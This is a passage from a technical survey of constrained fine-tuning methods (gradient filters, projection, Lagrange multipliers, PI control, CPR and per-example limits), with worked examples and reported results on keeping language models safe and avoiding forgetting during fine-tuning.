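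After a step s, the squared distance is ‖δ‖² + 2δ · s + ‖s‖². With κ = 1/η, the filter keeps the sum of the first two terms at or below r², so any overshoot takes the distance to at most √(r² + ‖s‖²). For example, a step of length 0.01 under a limit of 1 can reach 1.00005. The bound is loose for large steps, and at δ = 0 the filter cannot change the step because ∇g is zero. At a learning rate of 0.5, the first step in the example therefore still goes to 1.5.

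A developer who needs an exact limit therefore has to project as well. Combining filtering with projection can reduce the loss slightly faster than projection alone. In the two-parameter example, projection alone gave a loss of 3.24 after two steps and 3.09 after three. Filtering each step before projecting it gives 3.20 and 3.06, because the filter removes the outward part of the step before rescaling can shrink the sideways part.

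Momentum breaks the bound if the developer filters only the gradient. With the momentum rule from the projection example, a learning rate of 0.1 and κ = 10, δ reaches 1.50 on the third step, because the running total still contains the earlier outward gradients. *Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow* (Gao and Martínez, 2026) filters the acceleration instead, using a condition that also depends on the current velocity, so braking can begin before the parameters reach the limit. The paper proves that the parameters stay inside the limit and, with suitable settings, converge as fast as under the unrestricted accelerated method. The proof covers only continuous motion and strongly convex losses, so it does not apply to neural networks. For a limit on distance, it is simpler to filter or project the complete step after the optimiser calculates it.

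### Limiting the loss on safety examples

Entesari and Fazlyab limited how much fine-tuning could raise the loss on safe answers, instead of how far it could move the parameters. They measured the change in loss on each of 5,000 prompts with safe answers. The average loss can improve even when some answers get much worse, for example if loss falls by 0.1 on 95 answers and rises by 1 on five. They therefore aimed to let loss rise by more than a threshold τ on at most a fraction α of the examples, which is known as a chance constraint.

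The number of failures gives no useful gradient because it stays constant until an example crosses the threshold τ. The method therefore replaces the count with the average of a ramp, max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0), where Δ is the rise in an example's loss. The ramp is never negative and is greater than 1 whenever Δ exceeds τ, so its average is at least the true fraction of failures. The restricted quantity g is this average minus α, so keeping g at or below zero guarantees that the fraction of failures is at most α.

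The main experiments used τ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and β = 10. With these values the ramp simplifies to 10 · max(Δ, 0), and the limit requires the average rise, counting improvements as zero, to be at most 0.005. This ensures that no more than 5% of the examples get worse by over 0.1. But the limit is on an average that gives every example that gets worse the same weight, so the experiments don't show that paying special attention to the worst cases helps. The exact limit also seems to have mattered little. With τ = 0, the starting model already violates the condition, but the harm score in a test on film reviews was 32.3%, compared with 32.0% at the standard setting.

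### Harm and accuracy

Entesari and Fazlyab tested Qwen-3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion. They first trained each model on the safe answers, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 examples. Half of these were harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other half came from one of three tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news by topic, or solving GSM8K mathematics problems. They compared the filter with seven other defences and ran each defence three times. The harm score is the percentage of 700 new harmful prompts for which a classifier flagged the model's response as harmful.

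The table gives harm and then accuracy, in per cent, for the mathematics task. It also shows four other defences. SafeGrad removes conflicts between the task gradient and a safety gradient, and AsFT penalises movement away from a safety-related direction. SafeLoRA projects parts of the finished update onto such directions, and Lisa alternates between task and safety training.

| Method | Qwen 4B | Qwen 9B | Llama 8B |
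|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 35.0 / 17.0 | 54.6 / 25.0 | 78.6 / 17.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7 / 63.3 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 89.4 / 35.5 |
| Gradient filter | 36.0 / 26.7 | 54.8 / 32.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 |
| SafeGrad | 49.5 / 54.2 | 61.3 / 31.7 | 82.4 / 35.8 |
| AsFT | 34.8 / 13.8 | 52.9 / 23.5 | 79.6 / 20.5 |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8 / 13.5 | 50.1 / 25.8 | 77.8 / 17.3 |
| Lisa | 53.2 / 29.0 | 62.2 / 51.7 | 84.8 / 42.7 |

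The filter kept average harm within a percentage point of its level before fine-tuning, while accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points. AsFT and SafeLoRA also prevented a clear rise in harm, but their models learned little or no mathematics. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that the filter achieves the highest accuracy of the methods that keep harm at its earlier level.

That conclusion depends on how strictly one defines "the earlier level". On Llama, SafeGrad matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, nine points above the filter, with only three points more harm. On the smaller Qwen model, the filter's accuracy was almost 37 points lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. It also had a standard deviation of 11 points across the three runs, so the gain over safety training alone is uncertain. Holding harm steady does not make a model safe if it already gives harmful responses to 79% of the test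 prompts, as Llama did here.

The filter reduced accuracy much less on the easier tasks. For film reviews on the smaller Qwen model, accuracy was 95.7% with the filter and 97.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, while harm was 34.0% and 54.6%. On mathematics, reducing the share of harmful training examples from 50% to 5% raised accuracy with the filter only to 39.5%, compared with 66.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The filter therefore held back learning even when little of the data was harmful.

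### Where the guarantee weakens

The filter limits the loss on a fixed set of answers, which is only a proxy for harmful behaviour. Entesari and Fazlyab also applied it to models trained with Antibody, a stronger form of safety training. During fine-tuning on mathematics, harm rose from 20.4% to 34.7% on the smaller Qwen model, from 22.4% to 34.1% on the larger one and from 42.6% to 54.3% on Llama. They suggest that the safety loss did not fully capture the extra safety from Antibody, and that these models may have needed a smaller τ. The filter also does not limit how far the parameters move.

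The training procedure also doesn't guarantee that the safety loss stays within its limit. The mathematical guarantee requires exact values of g and its gradient, but the experiments used estimates of both from ten safety examples at each step. Suppose only one safety example in twenty has got worse. A batch of ten then contains none of the worse examples 60% of the time. On those steps the estimated gradient of g is zero, and the filter makes no correction. Entesari and Fazlyab propose adding a safety margin to the estimate of g. This would make the filter react earlier on other steps, but it wouldn't help on these, because a zero gradient gives no direction for a correction.

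The optimiser is another source of error. The derivation assumes that each step equals ηd, but the experiments used AdamW, which adds momentum and rescales every entry. At the study's learning rate of 0.00001, κ is 100,000, so even a small violation can produce a very large correction. AdamW would shrink that correction. Its running estimate of gradient size would then stay high, which would also shrink later steps on the task. This might explain some of the lost accuracy, but the study did not test it.

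The filter roughly doubled the time per training step on the smaller Qwen model, from 137 to 282 milliseconds, because it needs a separate gradient for the safety examples. A filter on distance would avoid this extra time, since its gradient is 2δ. Entesari and Fazlyab also tried a primal-dual variant, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training and needs only one backward pass. On mathematics, harm was 38.0% with the primal-dual variant and 30.3% with the filter, but on the other two tasks harm differed by no more than about two points. Accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points on any task. In this comparison, the filter's accuracy on mathematics was 14.0%, lower than the model's 17.0% before fine-tuning.

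## Lagrange multipliers that adjust the penalty

The gradient filter recalculates its penalty coefficient from scratch at every step. A Lagrange multiplier instead carries over from one step to the next, rising while the weights break the limit and falling while they have slack. If g(δ) ≤ 0 expresses the limit, the problem to solve is

min over δ, max over λ ≥ 0, of L(θ0 + δ) + λ g(δ)

where λ is the multiplier. If δ breaks the limit, g is positive and the maximum over λ is infinite. If δ respects the limit, the maximum is at λ = 0 or g = 0, and only the task loss remains. Minimising over δ therefore gives the same answer as the hard limit.

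Gradient descent can't work with an infinite maximum, so training alternates between two small updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + ν g(δ))

δ ← δ − η(∇L(θ0 + δ) + λ ∇g(δ))

The first update changes the multiplier λ in proportion to the violation, at a rate ν that the developer chooses. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps λ from turning negative when the weights are inside the limit, because a negative λ would push them outward. The second update is an ordinary gradient step on a penalised loss with coefficient λ. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case ν = 0.

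For the one-parameter example, write the limit as g(δ) = ½(δ² − 1). Its slope is δ, so λ has the same effect as the L2-SP coefficient. Training can settle at the limit only if δ − 3 + λδ = 0 at δ = 1, which gives λ = 2. If the best update moves from 3 to 6, λ rises to 5 and δ still ends at 1. In the two-parameter example, λ settles at about 3.48. The developer doesn't have to search for these values. If the best update were 0.5, which is within the limit, λ would stay at zero and training would reach 0.5, whereas the barrier stopped it at 0.40.

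### Breaking the limit during training

The multiplier normally starts at zero, and under these updates only a violation can raise it, so the weights have to break an active limit before the multiplier can hold them back. The total violation grows as ν shrinks. In the example, λ has to climb from 0 to 2, so the values of g add up to 2/ν from the moment λ leaves zero for good. A positive starting value for λ would reduce this violation, but the developer would have to guess it. Training would correct a wrong guess, unlike a wrong fixed coefficient.

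The table shows δ at a learning rate of 0.1. The last column includes a damping term, explained below.

| Step | ν = 0.1 | ν = 1 | ν = 1, damped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 1.87 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 16 | 1.70 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 1.45 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 30 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

With ν = 1, δ peaks at 1.43. The multiplier λ keeps rising as long as δ is above 1, so it has reached 2.49 by the time δ returns to the limit. This is too high, so δ falls to 0.91 before λ comes down and δ crosses the limit again. With ν = 0.1, δ does not swing like this, but it peaks at 1.87 and is still well above the limit after 30 steps.

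A linear approximation near the solution shows when the swings occur. Let x = δ − 1 and y = λ − 2, and treat training as continuous motion in which each step takes a time η. Only the ratio q = ν/η then matters:

dx/dt = −3x − y, dy/dt = qx

The 3 is the curvature of the task loss, which is 1, plus that of the penalty, which is 2. Trying solutions proportional to e^(st) gives

s² + 3s + q = 0, so s = (−3 ± √(9 − 4q))/2

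When q exceeds 2.25, the number under the root is negative, and δ swings from one side of the limit to the other while the gap shrinks. This threshold assumes infinitely small steps, and at a learning rate of 0.1 it is nearer 2.7. The two undamped runs in the table have q = 1 and q = 10. If the best update is 6, the 3 in the equation becomes 6 and swings begin only above q = 9. Curvature damps the motion, and without it the equation would be s² + q = 0 and δ would never settle.

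Training can produce many models that break the limit and still end with one that respects it, but if the updates oscillate, the final model may break it too. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, stress that the usual guarantees for alternating updates cover only the average over training, while developers deploy the last model. Their example is a model that has two possible answers and may give the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. With both step sizes at 0.6, plain updates kept oscillating, while updates with a correction for the previous step converged. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model for helpfulness under a limit on a learned safety cost. The corrected method met the limit with competitive helpfulness scores, and the plain one ended with worse safety scores.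 They deliberately chose large step sizes, so this is evidence about such settings, and a smaller step size for the multiplier might have narrowed the gap.

A limit on distance can be enforced more simply by projecting the weights back within it. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a limit directly when projection takes little compute or a suitable reparameterisation exists, and a norm ball meets both conditions. They recommend multipliers for large networks when neither option is available, as with a limit on the loss on safety examples.

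### Damping the multiplier

One way to reduce oscillation is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty on violations. For one limit, training minimises

L(θ0 + δ) + (1/2c)[max(0, λ + c g(δ))² − λ²]

with a positive coefficient c. Its gradient is ∇L + max(0, λ + cg)∇g, so the weights respond to λ + cg instead of λ. The extra term reacts to the current violation immediately, whereas λ has to accumulate it over many steps. If λ + cg is negative, the weights are far enough inside the limit that the penalty has no effect on them.

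PI control (proportional-integral control, a standard method for thermostats and other machinery) changes the multiplier's update instead:

λ ← max(0, λ + ν g(δₜ) + ω[g(δₜ) − g(δₜ₋₁)])

The new term depends on how fast the violation is changing. While a violation is shrinking, the term is negative, so λ stops rising sooner. The term also raises λ before the weights reach the limit, because g rises as they approach it. In the damped run (ω = 4), λ has already reached 1.19 when δ is 0.98, and δ peaks at 1.09 instead of 1.43.

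Near the solution of the example, either method changes the equation for s to

s² + (3 + ω)s + q = 0

with c in place of ω for the augmented Lagrangian. At q = 10, any ω above about 3.3 prevents oscillation.

This match is a case of a more general result. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that when a requirement is an exact equality, the two methods produce identical weights at every step if ω = c and the multipliers start at corresponding values. This holds for any first-order optimiser, including Adam. For an inequality, such as a limit on distance, the two methods can settle at the same solutions but may take different paths, because they apply the maximum with zero at different points in the calculation.

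The equivalence between PI control and the augmented Lagrangian also requires exactly one weight step per multiplier update. If there are several, PI control matches the augmented Lagrangian only on the first step, then minimises the ordinary penalised loss with λ fixed. The equivalence also fails for second-order optimisers, because the two methods have the same gradients but different curvatures. In both cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly.

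Too much damping slows convergence. With ω = 4 and q = 10, the roots are −2 and −5. With ω = 97, the slower root is about −0.1, so the gap takes twenty times as long to close. The curvature also rises to about 100, so the learning rate has to stay below about 0.02. The best ω depends on the curvature at a solution that the developer hasn't found yet. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest borrowing a schedule from the augmented Lagrangian. In a one-variable test, they doubled ω whenever a step failed to shrink the violation by at least 1%, which stopped the variable from overshooting.

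Damping can also determine whether training reaches the right answer. On the cosine example, where no fixed coefficient works, plain multiplier updates also fail. The penalised loss curves downward for every λ, so the motion has negative damping. At a limit of ε = 0.5, the equation is roughly s² − 1.15s + 0.75q = 0, so any small gap grows. In the plain runs by Ramirez and colleagues, x either oscillated around the answer or got stuck at an end of its range. PI control adds 0.75ω to the middle coefficient, which becomes positive once ω passes about 1.54. At ε = 0.8, the threshold is about 4.6. With ω = 12, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct answer, arcsin ε, for all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

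### One run instead of a search

The strongest practical argument for multipliers is that the rate ν is easier to choose than a penalty coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values as coefficients and as multiplier rates for the classifier that has to give one class an average probability of at least 70%.

| Value | Fixed coefficient: probability / accuracy | Multiplier rate: probability / accuracy |
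|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% / 99.8% | 59.6% / 96.3% |
| 0.00215 | 50.0% / 99.8% | 70.0% / 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% / 99.5% | 70.0% / 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% / 74.0% | 70.0% / 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% / 50.0% | 70.0% / 84.3% |

Fifteen of the 20 rates came within a percentage point of the target, while none of the coefficients did. The successful rates ranged from 0.00215 to 100. Of the five that failed, one was zero, which leaves training unrestricted, and the other four were too low for the multiplier to rise far enough in 10,000 training steps. At a rate of 0.001, the multiplier reached only 1.63. In the successful runs it finished at 1.83 or slightly above, between the adjacent grid coefficients 1 and 2.15.

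Much of the drop in accuracy from 99.8% to 84.3% is unavoidable, because only half of the examples belong to the class that must receive 70% of the probability. The test used only a linear model and 400 data points, and plain updates without damping were enough. A large network may need well-chosen values for both ω and ν, which would make the method less convenient.

Updating the multiplier adds little computation because it requires only the value of g, which the penalised run computes anyway. Training took 5.2% longer than with a fixed penalty on this task and 1.6% longer on the digit-recognition network with a limit on active weights. By comparison, the search for a fixed coefficient on the digit network took seven runs.

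A multiplier that never stops growing often means that nothing satisfies the limit, which Ramirez and colleagues consider a useful diagnostic. A limit on distance alone can't cause this, because δ = 0 satisfies it, but a combination of limits can. Suppose the developer of the one-parameter model requires a distance of at most 1 and a task loss of at most 1. The task loss limit requires δ to be at least 1.59. Training ends with δ between 1 and 1.59, which violates both limits, and both multipliers grow for as long as training runs. A multiplier that is still rising when training ends may also be slow, as in the run at 0.001. In that case the violation shrinks as λ grows.

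### Constrained Parameter Regularization

Franke, Koehler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization*, gave every weight matrix its own limit and its own multiplier. Their method, CPR, limits the size of the weights themselves and replaces ordinary weight decay. For a matrix W with size R(W) = ½‖W‖² and bound K, each training step does the following:

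1. Take an ordinary optimiser step on the task loss.
2. Set λ ← max(0, λ + μ(R(W) − K)), using the weights from before that step.
3. Subtract λW, again using the earlier weights, from the result.

The pull in step 3 does not enter the optimiser's momentum, and the learning rate does not scale it. Franke and colleagues derive CPR from the augmented Lagrangian, but because they update λ after every weight step, the rule in step 2 is the same as the plain update, without the extra damping. The results barely depended on μ. When they trained a small GPT-2 model with values from 0.01 to 10, perplexity was 20.90 or 20.91 every time. They used μ = 1 in all the main experiments.

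The bound K matters much more. They tried four ways to set it:

- the same value for every matrix
- a multiple of each matrix's initial size
- each matrix's size after a chosen number of training steps
- its size at the first inflection point, where growth begins to slow down

The last two worked best. A good default for the third was twice the number of learning-rate warmup steps. Setting the bound too late can be harmful. In a test on outlining organs in medical scans, setting the bounds after 3,000 steps gave an overlap with the correct outlines of 84.2 out of 100, while waiting until 4,000 gave 55.4. The best weight decay setting scored 84.0.

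CPR's gains over weight decay were small in fine-tuning. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 75.52% accuracy with the best CPR setting and 75.39% with the best of five weight decay settings. Franke and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral 7B, an open language model, on 100,000 synthetic biomedical questions. On expert-labelled questions, CPR improved accuracy more than weight decay did at every learning rate they tried, averaged over three runs. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, CPR reduced the drop in performance by up to 3%, but only at some learning rates, so this is modest evidence that it reduces forgetting.

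A bound on weight size does not keep a model near its starting weights. For example, the matrix with rows (12, 0) and (0, 5) has a Frobenius norm of 13. A limit of 13 would allow training to reverse the sign of every entry, moving the matrix a distance of 26, but would not allow it to increase only the 12 to 12.1. The LoRA experiment is an exception because the trained matrices are A and B. The norm of their product is at most the product of their norms, so limiting the size of both also limits the update.

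To limit distance in full fine-tuning, the developer can replace W with δ in the second and third steps and set K = ½r². This requires a copy of the starting weights. The bound can't be set as a multiple of the starting distance, because that distance is zero for every layer and the bound would forbid all movement. The developer can instead fix a radius in advance, which needs no warm-up, or use the distance after a chosen number of steps, which leaves the limit unknown when training begins.

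With this version of CPR, δ in the one-parameter example (r = 1, μ = 1, learning rate 0.1) rises to 1.20, falls to 0.90 and rises again to 1.06. The multiplier λ settles at 0.2 instead of 2 because the learning rate no longer scales the pull. If the learning rate later drops to 0.01, λ has to fall to 0.02, and the weights spend some time inside the limit as it falls. Brief violations and slack matter little when the aim is better accuracy, but a developer who has promised a maximum distance would need to project the final weights back within it.

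CPR increases training time by up to about 6%. Franke and colleagues expect that the multipliers will rarely settle exactly in practice, because each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. A limit on distance avoids another source of noise, because the distance can be computed exactly at every step, while the average loss has to be estimated from the current batch.

### A limit for every example

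*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) restricts behaviour more finely than a limit on the average does, by assigning a separate limit and multiplier to each training example. If fᵢ is the restricted loss on example i, training minimises the average task loss subject to fᵢ ≤ ε for every i. A limit on the average of fᵢ would use one multiplier for all the examples. With separate multipliers, the one on an easy example can stay near zero while the one on a difficult example grows.

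Training used the augmented Lagrangian, with a few weight steps between multiplier updates. In the safety experiment, a 7-billion-parameter language model had to stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary instructions. The probability of a refusal had to be above one threshold for each unsafe prompt and below another for each harmless prompt. These limits apply to the model's outputs and do not bound how far its weights move.

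The table compares the methods on new examples from three tasks. The first number in each cell is the average restricted loss among the worst 5% of examples, and the second is the average task objective. Lower is better for both.

| Task | Fixed penalty | Limit on the average | Limit per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.32 / 1.9 | 0.31 / 0.38 | 0.09 / 0.19 |
| Ranking text passages | 105 / 33 | 120 / 42 | 2.4 / 8.2 |
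| Choosing when to use a tool | 16 / 8.2 | 18 / 7 | 9.4 / 7.5 |

Per-example limits reduced the worst violations on all three tasks. They also achieved a better average objective than the average limit did on the first two, but on tool use the difference was within the variation between runs. On the ranking task, neither a stricter average limit nor a larger fixed penalty removed the largest violations.

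In the safety experiment, the model with per-example limits refused every unsafe prompt in the test set, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Average limits and the other methods reached the same refusal rate only when the win rate fell by 9%. The unsafe prompts were new but came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the result does not guarantee that the model would refuse other kinds of unsafe request.

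A limit on every example is fragile if a few examples are mislabelled or conflict with the task, because their multipliers can grow without end. Hounie and colleagues therefore let training relax each limit from ε to ε + uᵢ at a cost of βuᵢ², where the developer chooses β. For a given multiplier λᵢ, the cheapest relaxation is the one that minimises βuᵢ² − λᵢuᵢ, which is uᵢ = λᵢ/(2β). Training therefore doesn't need to store uᵢ. In the plain multiplier update, it is enough to subtract this amount from the violation:

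λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + ν(fᵢ − ε − λᵢ/(2β)))

The multiplier now stops growing once it reaches 2β times the violation. (The augmented version that they used also rescales λ and its quadratic coefficient.)

The relaxation turns a hard limit back into a soft one. Applied to distance in the one-parameter example, it gives δ = 1.29 with β = 2 and δ = 1.05 with β = 20, and only an infinite β brings δ back to 1. In a second safety test, a classifier judged 96% of responses harmless with strict per-example limits, 77% with β = 20 and 60% with β = 10. But the relaxed models stayed closer to the helpful reference model on ordinary instructions. Their average divergence was 0.12 with β = 20 and 0.087 with β = 10, compared with 0.2 under the strict limits.

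## What each kind of limit costs in task performance

A limit on distance reduces task performance only when the best weights for the task lie outside it, and the reduction depends on how far outside they are. In the one-parameter example, the best update is 3, so under a limit of r < 3 the lowest loss any method can reach is ½(3 − r)².

| Limit r | Lowest loss | Loss saved by raising r by 0.1 | 3 − r |
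|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.125 | 0.245 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.195 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relaxing the limit slightly reduces the task loss by about 3 − r per unit of distance. The Lagrange multiplier measures this rate because it cancels the slope of the task loss at the best permitted point. Its value depends on how the developer writes the limit. For |δ| − r ≤ 0, the multiplier is 3 − r. For ½(δ² − r²) ≤ 0, the form used earlier, it is (3 − r)/r, so the developer has to multiply it by r to get the reduction in loss per unit of distance.

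The same holds with many parameters. In the two-parameter example, the multiplier settled at 3.48 under a limit of 1, so raising the limit to 1.1 should lower the task loss by about 0.35. It actually falls by 0.33, from 3.05 to 2.72. Training with projection doesn't produce a multiplier, but under a Frobenius limit the length of the task gradient at the final weights equals it. Under a limit on the largest entry, raising r gives every weight at the limit more room, so the task loss initially falls at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute gradients of those weights.

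### Equal distance, equal cost

If two methods both find the best weights within the same distance, measured in the same norm, they end with the same task loss. Their losses can differ if one misses the intended distance. Suppose a developer wants a limit of 1 and chooses every setting on the assumption that the best update has size 3, but its size turns out to be different. The table gives the final task loss.

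| Method | Best update 0.5 | Best update 3 | Best update 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection or multiplier | 0 | 2 | 12.5 |
| L2-SP, λ = 2 | 0.056 | 2 | 8 |
| Barrier, μ = 0.1 | 0.005 | 2.10 | 12.6 |

L2-SP has the lowest loss in the last column only because δ has moved to 2, twice the limit. In the first column, L2-SP and the barrier raise the loss even though the limit excludes nothing.

A penalty that begins only at the limit can avoid both errors. If the limit is g ≤ 0, training minimises the task loss plus μ · max(0, g). *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that this gives exactly the constrained solutions whenever μ exceeds the multiplier, provided that the task loss plus the multiplier times g never falls below the best task loss within the limit. In the one-parameter example, where g = |δ| − 1, any μ above 2 gives δ = 1, so the developer needs only an upper estimate of the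 multiplier. But if the best update moves to 6, the multiplier rises to 5, and μ = 3 lets δ reach 3. The proof's condition fails on the loss 4.5 − δ⁴/18, for which no L2-SP coefficient works. This penalty still works there, but μ has to exceed 2.22, ten times the multiplier, to stop δ from jumping to 3.

Imperfect optimisation also causes differences. In an earlier example, projection with Adam ended at a loss of 2.67, although a loss of 2.34 was possible within the limit. Tuning takes extra computing time, and on the task with a 70% target, the coefficient search never reached that target. A developer who sets a radius avoids that search, but still has to find the radius that gives the most accurate model. Tian and colleagues, who developed selective projection decay, consider projection hard to tune because a radius is not an intuitive number.

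### Hard limits and penalties on image classifiers

Gouk and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of hard limits with distance penalties. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it dates from 2020 and covers only image classifiers. They took two networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet-101 and the much smaller EfficientNetB0, and fine-tuned them on seven datasets with between 1,020 and 10,518 training images. They used the same automatic search to choose settings for the penalties and for the projections that enforce the hard limits, then trained each network five times with Adam, using different random seeds.

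The table shows average test accuracy for ResNet-101, in per cent. "L2" stands for the Frobenius norm, and the L2 penalty is L2-SP.

| Dataset | No limit | L2 penalty | MARS penalty | L2 projection | MARS projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 51.8 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Butterflies | 70.0 | 76.6 | 69.5 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| Flowers | 76.7 | 83.1 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| Pets | 84.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 90.5 | 89.2 |
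| Public figures | 75.4 | 83.8 | 79.2 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Textures | 66.2 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Caltech objects | 75.3 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| Average rank | 6.71 | 4.00 | 5.57 | 2.57 | 1.86 |

The ranks run from 1 (best) to 7. DELTA, which penalises changes in the network's internal features, ranked 4.14. Label smoothing, which softens the training labels and does not restrict the weights, ranked 3.14, ahead of both distance penalties.

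L2 projection beat the L2 penalty by an average of 2.7 points across seven datasets, but Aircraft accounted for half of the total difference. The average gap on the other six was 1.6 points, and the penalty did better on Caltech. On EfficientNetB0, unrestricted fine-tuning did worst on every dataset, and the L2 penalty raised accuracy on Aircraft from 54.6% to 69.3%, a much larger gain than on ResNet-101.

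Gouk and colleagues conclude that enforcing a hard limit throughout training regularises better than adding a penalty. They suggest that penalties did worse because people stop training when accuracy levels off. With the MARS penalty, the training loss was still falling at that point or levelled off much later, so the weights had not reached the balance between task loss and penalty set by the penalty coefficient. Projection, which enforces the hard limit, doesn't depend on reaching that balance.

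Besides hardness, the MARS penalty and MARS projection also differ in how many rows they restrict at once. The MARS norm is the sum of absolute values in whichever row has the largest such sum, so its gradient is zero for all the other rows, and the penalty pulls back only one row per layer at each step. Projection restricts every row. This may be why the penalty did so much worse than projection, and on two datasets slightly worse than no limit at all.

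On the pet photographs, both the MARS penalty and MARS projection kept layers closer to their starting weights than unrestricted training did. Although many layers of the projected networks finished training at their limits, these networks were more accurate on new images than the unrestricted ones, and they were most accurate at the tuned radii.

Such a gain is more likely when training data are scarce, because scarcity increases overfitting. MARS projection added 10.7 points on the flower dataset, which had ten training images per category. But the amount of data doesn't explain all the differences. The public figures dataset was the largest of the seven, with about 127 training images per person, and it had the second-largest gain, 13.4 points.

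### Editing facts in a language model

Another early experiment shows most clearly how the radius affects the trade-off between learning new facts and keeping old ones. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to replace selected facts, such as changing a dancer's birthplace from Sydney to London. They wanted to limit the rise in loss on all other facts, but this took too much computation, so they limited how far the weights could move instead. They tried limiting the Frobenius norm of the change and its largest absolute entry, and the second gave consistently more stable results. They enforced it by clamping each weight's change after every Adam step.

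The table shows the results of changing 32 facts by training only the first block of the network. Before the edit, the model answered 28.9% of all fact questions correctly.

| Largest change per weight | Edited facts correct | Other facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 27.8% |
| 0.002 | 58.1% | 23.5% |
| 0.004 | 71.3% | 17.7% |
| No limit | 75.0% | 0.3% |

As the limit rises, the gain on the edited facts for each point lost on the others shrinks quickly. Raising the limit from 0.001 to 0.002 gained about ten points on the edited facts for every point lost on the others, and going from 0.002 to 0.004 gained about two. Removing the limit gained less than four points on the edited facts, and the model lost almost all the others. Zhu and colleagues chose the limit that gave the best average of the two scores, but a developer who cared more about the other facts would choose a smaller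 one.

The starting model also mattered. After the team trained BERT on the whole collection of facts, the model answered 50.5% correctly. The team then edited 32 facts by fine-tuning the last block. With a limit, accuracy was 77.8% on the edited facts and 43.4% on the others. Without one, it was 82.5% and 1.1%. The limit therefore lowered accuracy on the edited facts by about five points but preserved most of the model's other knowledge.

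### Penalties on newer language models

Recent studies of language models vary the coefficient of a penalty more often than the radius of a hard limit. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 395,000 mathematics examples, then tested them on GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and MBPP (short programming problems). Each table cell gives the three percentage scores in that order.

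| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.5 / 49.6 / 28.4 | 26.0 / 54.3 / 38.0 |
| No limit | 63.4 / 45.6 / 16.8 | 67.0 / 45.3 / 17.8 |
| L2 penalty | 62.9 / 48.4 / 24.8 | 66.9 / 51.3 / 33.6 |
| Equal blend with starting weights | 53.3 / 50.1 / 25.6 | 57.0 / 53.3 / 34.6 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 60.4 / 44.3 / 25.8 | 63.8 / 51.0 / 34.0 |

The L2 penalty lowered the mathematics score by at most half a point and prevented between two-thirds and four-fifths of the losses on MMLU and MBPP. Halving the finished update protected those two scores slightly better but lowered the mathematics score by about ten points, which fits the earlier argument that a shrunken update has the wrong proportions.

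A small loss in task performance can also mean that the penalty is weak. In the same paper's image experiments, the L2 penalty reduced a ResNet-50's average accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2 points, but its ImageNet accuracy still fell from 79.0% to 44.8%, compared with 36.9% without the penalty. The paper's own method, FLOW, reduces forgetting without a distance penalty by giving more weight to training examples that the starting model already handles well. Gemma fine-tuned with FLOW scored 62.6% on GSM8K, 49.3% on MMLU and 26.8% on MBPP.

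Other studies show larger losses in task performance with larger coefficients. In *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?* (2025), raising the coefficient for a LLaMA-3 model steadily improved its perplexity on general text but lowered its accuracy on PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) tested combinations of ordinary weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Some combinations left the model better at mathematics than before fine-tuning but worse at programming, the task it was being trained for.

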